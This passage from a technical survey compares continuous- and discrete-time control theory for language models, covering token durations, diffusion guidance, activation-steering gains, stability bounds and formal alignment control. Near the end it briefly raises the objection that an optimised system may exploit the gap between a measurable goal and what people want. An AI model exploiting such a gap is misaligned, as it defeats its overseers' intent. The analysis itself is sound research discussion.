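where s is the usual attention score. With all durations equal to 1, this is standard attention. The trained weights stay as they are, so one can run existing models with other durations. A token's position becomes the sum of the durations before it, which may be a fraction.

They tried this on six models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In one example, they wrote a prompt containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentions. As the duration of each "apple" falls from 1 to 0.1, Llama 3's most likely answer changes from 4 to 3, then to 2, then to 1.

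For a larger test, they used 200 questions about repeated words and 200 tutorials in which the model had to count the steps. They recorded how many different numbers became the top answer as the durations shrank, divided by the number expected. For four apples, the expected answers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a model that always answered 4 would score 25%. The averages were:

| | If the answer never changed | Observed, any number counts | Observed, only expected numbers count |
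|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | 26% | 74% | 68% |
| Steps of a tutorial | 22% | 67% | 61% |

Marro and colleagues summarise these results as 190% more distinct answers for words and 205% more for longer passages. Only the first figure includes unexpected numbers. Under the stricter rule, which counts only expected numbers, the figure for words is 170%. Results also varied considerably by model. On repeated words, Llama 3 reached 89% under the stricter rule and Gemma 1 only 35%.

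The answers are surprisingly orderly for inputs that the models never saw in training, but the attention formula explains much of this without any notion of time. Apart from the effect of their positions, four identical tokens of duration ½ together receive the same weight as two tokens of duration 1. If a model estimates the number of apples from the total attention they receive, its answer has to be 2, so duration here could just as well be interpreted as a weight on each token.

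An experiment with sums supports the same conclusion. Shortening the "13" in 24 + 13 moved most models towards the answer they would give if that number had a single digit. Five of the six did so cleanly in 77% to 90% of the cases in which they had originally got the first digit right, but Llama 3 did so in only 26%. Llama 3 encodes "13" as a single token, so halving its weight doesn't make it resemble a shorter number, as it can when a model such as Llama 2 encodes the two digits separately.

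Marro and colleagues also stretched whole sentences. This changed the output, which they take as evidence that duration is an intrinsic property. But in their formula, multiplying every duration by the same number leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the number cancels. So if they stretched every token in the input, the change in output must have come from the positions. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had almost no effect, as expected, since most of these models encode relative positions.

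They call the results incompatible with a discrete interpretation, but this is true only if that interpretation requires the answer to stay the same when the attention weights change. A direct test would change the weights while keeping the positions at whole numbers, then change the positions while keeping the weights fixed. If changing the weights alone produces the sequence 4, 3, 2, 1, the models represent an amount, not a length of time. In another experiment, several models given a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" gave green as its most common colour. This result concerns a continuous state, which doesn't require continuous time.

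### A hidden state that moves between tokens

A model can also be built so that its state changes between tokens, rather than reinterpreted as if it did. *Text Generation as Continuous Latent Dynamics via Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) introduces the Continuous-Time Latent Language Model, whose hidden state follows a learned differential equation between one token and the next. Training maximises a reward and penalises departures from the probabilities of an existing language model, a common combination in alignment training. The paper reports better text and greater efficiency than existing methods.

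In control terms this is a hybrid system, because the state changes smoothly between tokens, with a discrete choice at each token. If the state always evolves for one unit of time before the next token, the differential equation and its solver amount to a fixed map from one token to the next, and the text still advances in discrete steps. Continuous time would matter if the gaps between tokens varied, for example with the pauses in speech, or if a user could let the state evolve for longer before a difficult word.

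### Jumps at any moment

Diffusion language models start from pure noise and refine the whole text together, rather than generating it from left to right. Time in these models is therefore the level of noise that remains. There are two families, one with discrete states and one with continuous states, and both use continuous time.

The discrete family usually starts with every position masked. It is based on the *continuous-time Markov chain*, which stays in one state for a random length of time and then jumps to another, as the number of people in a shop does. When the chain is in state x, the probability that it jumps to state y in a short interval of length h is about r(x, y) · h, where r(x, y) is the rate of that jump. For text, a jump replaces a mask with a word, and the network computes the rates.

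Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Language Models*, illustrate the role of step length with a language that has only two texts, "new york" and "san diego". Suppose both positions are masked and each gets its word at a random moment between 0 and 1. In continuous time, the two positions practically never change at the same instant. If "new" appears first, the network can give "york" a probability of 100%. But a computer takes steps of finite length and draws all the words within a step independently. With a single step, half of the texts are "new diego" or "san york". With n equal steps, both words fall within the same step with probability 1/n, so the share of invalid texts is 1/(2n), or 5% for ten steps and 0.5% for a hundred.

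Here, as with the heated room, the differential equation comes first and the program approximates it. The equation describes the probabilities of the states. More steps make the approximation better but take longer. An ordinary language model doesn't have this approximation error, because it draws "new" and then computes the probabilities for the second word with "new" already in place.

### Flows from noise to text

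The continuous family represents words as vectors and moves them along an ordinary differential equation. Lee and colleagues represent each word by a vector with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. They train by flow matching, the technique that *UniSteer* applies to activations, but here it produces a text instead of an edit to a model's state. The velocity is

dx/dt = (D(x, t) − x) / (1 − t)

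where D contains the predicted probabilities of each word at each position. The state moves towards the current prediction at the speed that would bring it there by t = 1. If the entry for "york" is 0.6 at t = 0.8 and the predicted probability is 0.9, the entry rises at a rate of 1.5. At the end, the program picks the word with the largest entry at each position.

Large steps cause errors here too. In the toy language, the prediction from pure noise is 50% for each word, so a single Euler step ends at this useless average. But the equation is deterministic, so each starting noise leads to exactly one final text, and a network can learn this mapping directly and skip the small steps. Lee and colleagues train it partly by requiring that one long jump give the same result as two shorter ones, much like Jemley's check that the result doesn't depend on the solver. On two standard collections of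 text, their model reached in one step roughly the quality that fast discrete diffusion models reach in eight.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LangFlow*, move learned embeddings, which have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. They replace t with the logarithm of the noise-to-signal ratio as the time variable, because the difficulty of the prediction depends on the amount of noise. Their model had a generative perplexity of 36.5 on OpenWebText, better than those of the discrete diffusion models they compared it with. Generative perplexity is the perplexity another model assigns to the generated text. Repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict, so this measure is weaker evidence of quality than ordinary perplexity on human text.

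### Guidance as control

A diffusion model provides a rough draft of the whole text long before any word is final. A controller can therefore evaluate the likely end of a sentence while the beginning can still change. This could ease a problem with ordinary language models, whose controllers have to evaluate unfinished sentences.

In its simplest form, guidance adds a second velocity to the model's own:

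dx/dt = b(x, t) + λ ∇ log p(c | x)

Here b is the velocity without guidance, p(c | x) is a classifier's probability that the draft x will have the desired property c, and λ is the guidance strength. The control is closed-loop because the program computes the gradient from the current draft. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) was an early use of such gradients. It trained the classifier on noisy drafts, to suit the states it would have to classify, and took three gradient steps per diffusion step. To limit computation, it reduced the number of diffusion steps from 2,000 to 200.

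Discrete diffusion has no gradient with respect to the text, but one can steer it by multiplying the rate of each jump by the probability of the desired property after the jump, divided by the probability before it. If a certain word would reduce the probability that the text is harmless from 80% to 20%, the jump to that word occurs at a quarter of its original rate. Feedback is arguably more useful here than in a deterministic flow, because random jumps disturb the draft along the way, whereas the starting noise determines the whole path of a flow.

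Stronger guidance usually enforces the property better but makes the text worse. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the guidance strength at each step of LLaDA, a discrete diffusion language model. The policy can respond to the text as it develops, but the paper also looks for patterns in the strength that suit a task regardless of the input. If one pattern suits every input, a schedule fixed in advance would work as well. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) formulates control of any diffusion model as optimizing an objective while staying close to the original model.

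### Is ordinary generation badly controlled?

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation as Optimal Control*, use control theory to argue that diffusion is the better way to generate text. They describe generation as motion from noise to text that minimises a cost with two parts, the improbability of the final text and the energy ½|u|² added up along the way, where u is the velocity. The best velocity is u = −∇V, where V is the lowest cost still to come. It depends on the current state, so it is a feedback law. They then classify the existing kinds of model:

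- Ordinary language models are open-loop control by sudden impulses, one per token.
- Discrete diffusion is control of jump rates, without a gradient to follow.
- Diffusion over raw embeddings is feedback, but the velocity changes so abruptly from place to place that the solver needs very small steps.

Their own model, Manta-LM, first compresses text into a smoother space and then uses flow matching there.

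Some of the argument against ordinary language models depends on the choice of continuous time. Dong and colleagues find that these models use infinite energy, because each token changes the state instantly. By this measure, a savings account that receives its interest once a year would also need infinite energy. In discrete time, the energy would be the sum of the squared steps, which is finite.

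The label "open-loop" doesn't fit well either. In their equation, each update depends on the text so far, so it isn't fixed in advance. Pakniyat's term, an uncontrolled recursion, fits better. Generating one token at a time also doesn't have to be short-sighted, because multiplying correct next-token probabilities gives the correct probability of the whole text, as the "new york" example shows. But greedy decoding is short-sighted, and a real model's probabilities contain errors that it may be unable to correct later. Some diffusion models have an advantage here because they can revise earlier words.

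Flow matching also doesn't solve the stated control problem exactly. A straight line is the lowest-cost path between a given noise vector and a given text, but training pairs them at random, and averaging many crossing lines generally doesn't give the lowest-cost flow overall. The first part of the cost rewards text that resembles the training data, so using this method for alignment would require adding a cost for harmful text, which raises the familiar problem of measuring harm.

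### Uses for alignment so far

Guided diffusion is the part of this work that researchers have applied to alignment-type scores. One weakness of guidance is that later refinement steps can undo earlier corrections. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) addresses this by giving each token its own noise level, and so its own diffusion time, so that some tokens count as nearly finished while others can still change. In a detoxification test, it had a maximum toxicity of 12.2 and a perplexity of 26.0, compared with 14.5 and 32.0 for the alternative. In sentiment control, accuracy rose by more than 20% with less than a fifth of the steps.

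These improvements are useful, but the scores they improve are narrow, and a classifier that guides a draft misses the same problems as one that filters tokens. The most capable models still generate text one token at a time, so a method that needs a noisy draft of the whole text can't be applied to them directly.

The other continuous descriptions could contribute to alignment but have mostly served different purposes. Researchers have used controlled differential equations to study what state-space models can compute and to design better ones. Marro and colleagues use token durations to study models, but a designer could also lengthen the tokens of a safety instruction to give it more weight. Duration would then be a continuous control input for prompts, and it would be easy to test this method against repeating the instruction. The Continuous-Time Latent Language Model is already trained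 on a reward, which could include safety ratings, but the same is true of any model trained by reinforcement learning.

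## What is gained and lost between the continuous model and the discrete machine

The controller is ultimately a program that runs in steps, whether its designer starts from a continuous-time or a discrete-time description. A rule that works in a differential equation can fail in that program, even when the state is a single number.

### One gain, two answers

Let x be the distance between some quantity and its target, and let a controller reduce it in proportion to its size. In continuous time, the equation

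dx/dt = −K x

has the solution x(0) · e^(−Kt), which shrinks to zero for every positive gain K. The discrete version is

x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k) = (1 − K) x(k)

Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − K, so it shrinks only if K is between 0 and 2. Starting from x = 1, the results are:

| Time or step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5, continuous | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| K = 0.5, discrete | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
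| K = 2.5, continuous | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.00005 |
| K = 2.5, discrete | −1.50 | 2.25 | −3.38 | 5.06 |

With K = 0.5 the two versions roughly agree. With K = 2.5 the continuous version predicts an almost perfect correction, while the discrete one overshoots by more each time. The continuous controller weakens its push as x approaches the target. The discrete controller applies, for the whole step, a push that suits the distance at the start. (Gains between 1 and 2 also overshoot, but the distance still shrinks.)

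The safe range is narrower if the layers amplify errors. Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional steering across layers is stable for gains between

1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M

where M limits the factor by which a layer can stretch the average error. M = 1 gives the range from 0 to 2. M = 10 gives only 0.9 to 1.1, because a gain of 0.8 would leave a fifth of the error and the next layer could then double the original error. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a gain outside the range may still work. Farid measured stretching of about this size in Pythia, but only in each layer's most sensitive direction.

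### Steering too hard

A gain above 2 causes growing oscillations only if the controller repeatedly measures and corrects the same error. Many steering methods don't do this, and they fail differently when a designer sets the gain too high.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) test a method similar to the gain example. It measures an activation's component ρ along a direction for honesty. If ρ is below a boundary m, the method adds 2α(m − ρ) to it, which corresponds to a gain of K = 2α. At α = 1, the activation lands as far above the boundary as it was below. At α = 1.25, or K = 2.5, an activation that was 1 below lands 1.5 above. But it doesn't swing back, because the method corrects each token only once, and only if ρ is below m.

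Activation addition has no gain of this kind, since its push doesn't depend on the error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the push grows, the next-token probabilities approach the same values for every prompt. A very large steering vector almost entirely determines the direction of the activation it is added to, and normalisation keeps only the direction. For example, if two activations of length 10 point in opposite directions, adding the same perpendicular vector of length 1,000 to both leaves them about 1.1 degrees apart.

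The theorem matched tests on eleven language models, in which a few tokens dominated at high strengths, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for the concept of joy. Because this is saturation rather than instability, dividing the push into smaller steps wouldn't help, and the designer has to lower the strength instead.

### Random noise

Random disturbances widen the gap between the two descriptions. Suppose each discrete step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The distance x then settles into random fluctuations with variance

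1 / [K (2 − K)]

The continuous counterpart, with Brownian noise of the same strength, has variance 1/(2K), so a higher gain always lowers it. In the discrete version the variance is lowest at K = 1, where it is 1, compared with 0.5 in the continuous version. At K = 1.9 the discrete variance rises to 5.3, while the continuous variance falls to 0.26. No gain brings the discrete variance below that of a single step's noise, because the controller can respond to a disturbance only after it has occurred.

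Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, include such noise in a stability theorem for steering across tokens. Their controller, CLABS, measures how well the current activation matches a target direction and then decides at random whether to steer that token. The probability of steering rises with the current shortfall and with a running average of recent shortfalls. The theorem assumes that the measured match s follows

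s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) s₀ + g m(t) + η(t)

Here φ is the share of the match that carries over to the next token, s₀ is the level without steering, m(t) is 1 if the program steers and 0 if not, g is the effect of steering, and η is noise. If κ₁ is the gain on the current shortfall, κ₂ the gain on the average, and β the weight of the newest token in that average, the loop is stable when

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ g κ₂ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β, where a = φ − g κ₁

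With a = 0.5, the upper limit on gκ₂ is 1.5 if the average includes only the newest token (β = 1), but 28.5 if it covers roughly the last ten (β = 0.1). Averaging over more tokens therefore allows a larger gain but makes the controller respond more slowly.

Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee applies to the linear equation, not to actual text generation. It also requires the probability of steering to stay strictly between 0 and 1. If the gains are too high, a real run would probably alternate between steering every token and steering none.

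The experiments with CLABS support the more basic idea of steering only where it is needed. In toxicity steering on Gemma 2 2B, steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half raised it to 30.2, and steering a half selected by CLABS raised it to 23.9. A simpler rule, which has no memory and steers the worst-matching tokens, gave 24.5, so the memory made little difference to fluency.

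### How far a network can stray from its equation

Suppose someone proves that the solution of a differential equation stays safe, and a network approximates that solution with Euler steps. The proof covers the network only if the network stays close to the solution. The standard bound on the distance between them uses the *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the velocity can differ per unit of distance between two points, and a constant B, which limits how fast the velocity changes along the true path.

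A step of length h that starts on the true path misses by at most h²B/2. An error that is already there grows by at most a factor of 1 + hL. Adding up these contributions over a total time T gives

error ≤ (hB / 2L) · (e^(LT) − 1)

For a network with 32 layers, each a step of length one, and L = 0.5, the growth factor e^(LT) is e^16, or about nine million. Even if B is only 0.01, the bound is about 89,000, far more than the length of a typical activation. The network's activations could be almost anywhere, so we may not be able to conclude anything about the network from the safety proof for the equation.

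With L = 0.5, a layer can stretch a small difference by at most 50%, much less than Farid measured, so the assumption is not pessimistic. A slightly sharper version of the bound replaces e^16 with 1.5^32, or about 430,000, which is still useless. Dividing the same path into more layers would lower the bound, but bringing it down to B would take about 280 million layers.

This is only a worst-case bound, though, and the true error may be tiny. For example, dx/dt = 0.5x and dx/dt = −0.5x both have L = 0.5. Starting from 1, the exact solution of the first equation reaches about nine million after 32 units of time, while the Euler steps reach only 430,000. For the second equation, the exact solution and the Euler steps both go to zero and differ by at most 0.12 at any step. The bound misses this difference because L doesn't show whether a system drives states apart or pulls them together.

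### When the error stays small

A system is *contracting* if nearby states get closer over time. If every step multiplies existing errors by at most q < 1 and adds a new error of at most δ, the total error never exceeds δ/(1 − q). With δ = 0.01 and q = 0.6, the bound is 0.025. This bound requires the discrete step itself to contract, which a contracting equation doesn't guarantee. With K = 2.5, for example, the step pushes states apart even though the equation pulls them together.

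A language model can't contract in every direction, because it has to keep different prompts apart. But a safety controller needs contraction only in the directions that affect its score, provided errors in other directions have little effect on these.

The bound is also favourable over a few consecutive layers with small updates. For four layers with L = 0.1, it is about 2.5 B. A designer could therefore use a continuous proof for a few middle layers and analyse the others in discrete time.

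Developers can also choose the equation first and build the network to match. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) starts with the best schedule of weights for a continuous-depth model and assigns each layer the weights at its depth. A single bound covers the errors from approximating the schedule, the Euler steps and the limited training data. This method requires weights that vary smoothly with depth, so it doesn't cover models already trained in the ordinary way.

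### Sampled-data control

Engineers often regulate a continuous process with a controller that acts only at intervals. *Sampled-data control* is the theory of such systems, including what the process does between measurements.

The heated room's filter is meant to keep the temperature at 16 °C or above. With the outdoors at 5 °C and the room at 16.5 °C, it sets the heater to 2.05. If it holds that setting for one hour, the room cools to 16.27 °C, which is safe, but after three hours the room is at 15.94 °C, below the limit. To prevent this, the designer can measure more often or tighten the constraint. Raising the filter's limit to 16.1 °C keeps the room from ever falling below 16 °C, even if the filter measures only every three hours.

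Some simulated runs of Singh and colleagues' Barrier Lyapunov filter entered the forbidden margin, and they propose tightening for it. They argue that the error between updates is proportional to the interval, so tightening in proportion to the interval can absorb it. However, they don't calculate how much tightening is enough, so their stepwise filter has no guarantee yet.

The gain example can itself be a sampled-data system. Suppose the process is dx/dt = u, and the controller measures x at intervals of length T and holds u = −K x(k) in between. Then

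x(k+1) = (1 − KT) x(k)

exactly. With K = 2.5 and T = 1 the loop is unstable, but with T = 0.5 the factor is −0.25 and the distance shrinks quickly. An engineer whose gain is too high can therefore often fix the problem by measuring more often.

An ordinary language model has no state halfway between layers 7 and 8, or between one token and the next, so a controller can't measure more often than once per operation and has to use a lower gain instead. On the other hand, a filter that checks every token doesn't need an extra margin for what happens between tokens. Discrete-time control is therefore a better fit than sampled-data control, which becomes relevant when the model's instructions move something physical, such as a robot arm.

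*A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* (2025) constructs a continuous control problem whose discretisation gives the standard transformer encoder. It treats attention, normalisation and the per-token network as separate operations applied in sequence, as in a real layer. The architecture is therefore a numerical method for a continuous problem. This doesn't imply that a trained model's steps are accurate, and the model still never computes the states between those steps.

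### The two descriptions side by side

| | Continuous description | Discrete description |
|---|---|---|
| Available theorems | A larger body of theory, often with simpler conditions | Covers stability, optimal control, barriers and finite Markov chains |
| Computing cost | Low for closed-form corrections, higher for accurate solvers | One evaluation per layer or token, but a filter may have to try many inputs |
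| Sampling noise | Needs Brownian noise or random jumps | The draw of each token is part of the rule |
| Fidelity to the network | An approximation that needs checking | Exact about the steps, though often simplified in other ways |
| Ease of testing | Change the step size and compare, if the model permits it | Run the model and compare it with the prediction |
| Use with prompts | The result has to be rounded to tokens | Tokens are the natural input, but the search is enormous |
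| Use with activations | Gives a direction, but hides the upper limit on the gain | Gives the same direction and shows the limit |

The best argument for the continuous description is that it makes controllers easier to design. Suppose the safety score is h = 1 − x² and an input u changes x. In continuous time, with dx/dt = u, the barrier condition is −2xu ≥ −αh, which is linear in u. In discrete time, with x(k+1) = x + u, the condition is 1 − (x + u)² ≥ qh, which is quadratic in u. When a neural network computes the score, the linear condition still has the closed-form solution that BarrierSteer uses, while the discrete condition may require a search for u.

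Continuous methods also suit models whose developers can choose the number of steps. Jemley found that a continuous-depth model ran about as fast as an ordinary one. An adaptive solver also showed that different control settings produce paths with different curvature, which could help a designer decide where short steps are needed.

The discrete description has the advantage of representing the steps the program actually takes. It lets us predict the failure at K = 2.5 before anyone runs the controller, and it doesn't require short steps. Linear quadratic steering, for example, uses the layers' derivatives as they are. The discrete description seems the better default for a model that already exists. But a discrete theorem can still be about an oversimplified system, as with the linear equation behind CLABS.

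The choice between prompts and activations depends more on the kind of input than on how time is modelled. Vectors are easier to optimise than tokens, but they don't always control the model better. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), text scored 49.3 for coherence under activation steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting for internal traits such as personality, but was much worse at making the model imitate public figures.

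### Does alignment need formal control theory?

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that optimal control theory should be central to alignment research. According to Perrier, much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Control theory would provide explicit states, inputs and objectives, and a way to calculate how uncertain a guarantee is. Perrier also proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" with ten levels, from computer hardware to social institutions. A controller at one level would guarantee limits on its behaviour that designers at the next level could rely on.

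Perrier uses discrete-time difference equations for training and continuous-time stochastic differential equations for two AI systems that influence each other, without favouring either description of time.

The training example illustrates how much such a formal model assumes. The weights w and a safety score y follow

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise, y(t) = c · w(t) + noise

and the controller estimates the weights from the score. Suppose there are two weights and c = (1, 0). The score then depends only on the first weight, so the second can drift without any estimator noticing. In reality, developers can read every weight. They lack a formula for how the weights determine behaviour, and the example assumes this formula when it treats c as known.

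Perrier considers the objection that language models are too complex for formal control, and replies that stochastic and robust methods can handle uncertainty without a perfect model. This is a good reason to try approximate models. Another objection is that a system optimised for a measurable goal may exploit the difference between that goal and what people want. Perrier replies that every optimisation method has this problem, and that robust control can prepare for the worst case. The first point is true but doesn't solve the problem. Preparing for the worst case requires a known limit on the errors in the safety score, and nobody has one, as with the toxicity classifiers.

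Measuring the state is just as difficult. Herbster and colleagues also tested a method that moves every activation below the honesty boundary up to a fixed target. On Llama-3.3-70B, it raised the score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2%. It also damaged the model's general abilities, because activations from ordinary text unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the boundary, and the method moved them too. The method with the correction 2α(m − ρ) barely changes activations just below the boundary. It preserved the model's abilities better and still raised the MASK score to 75.5%.

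A better controller can thus limit the harm from a poor measurement, but neither a differential nor a difference equation would have revealed that the measurement was wrong. Perrier's stack suggests that formal control is easiest to apply at the levels that matter least for alignment. Engineers already regulate voltages and schedule computing jobs with well-understood methods, but the model's internal states are only partly observable, and the goals at the levels above them depend on human values.
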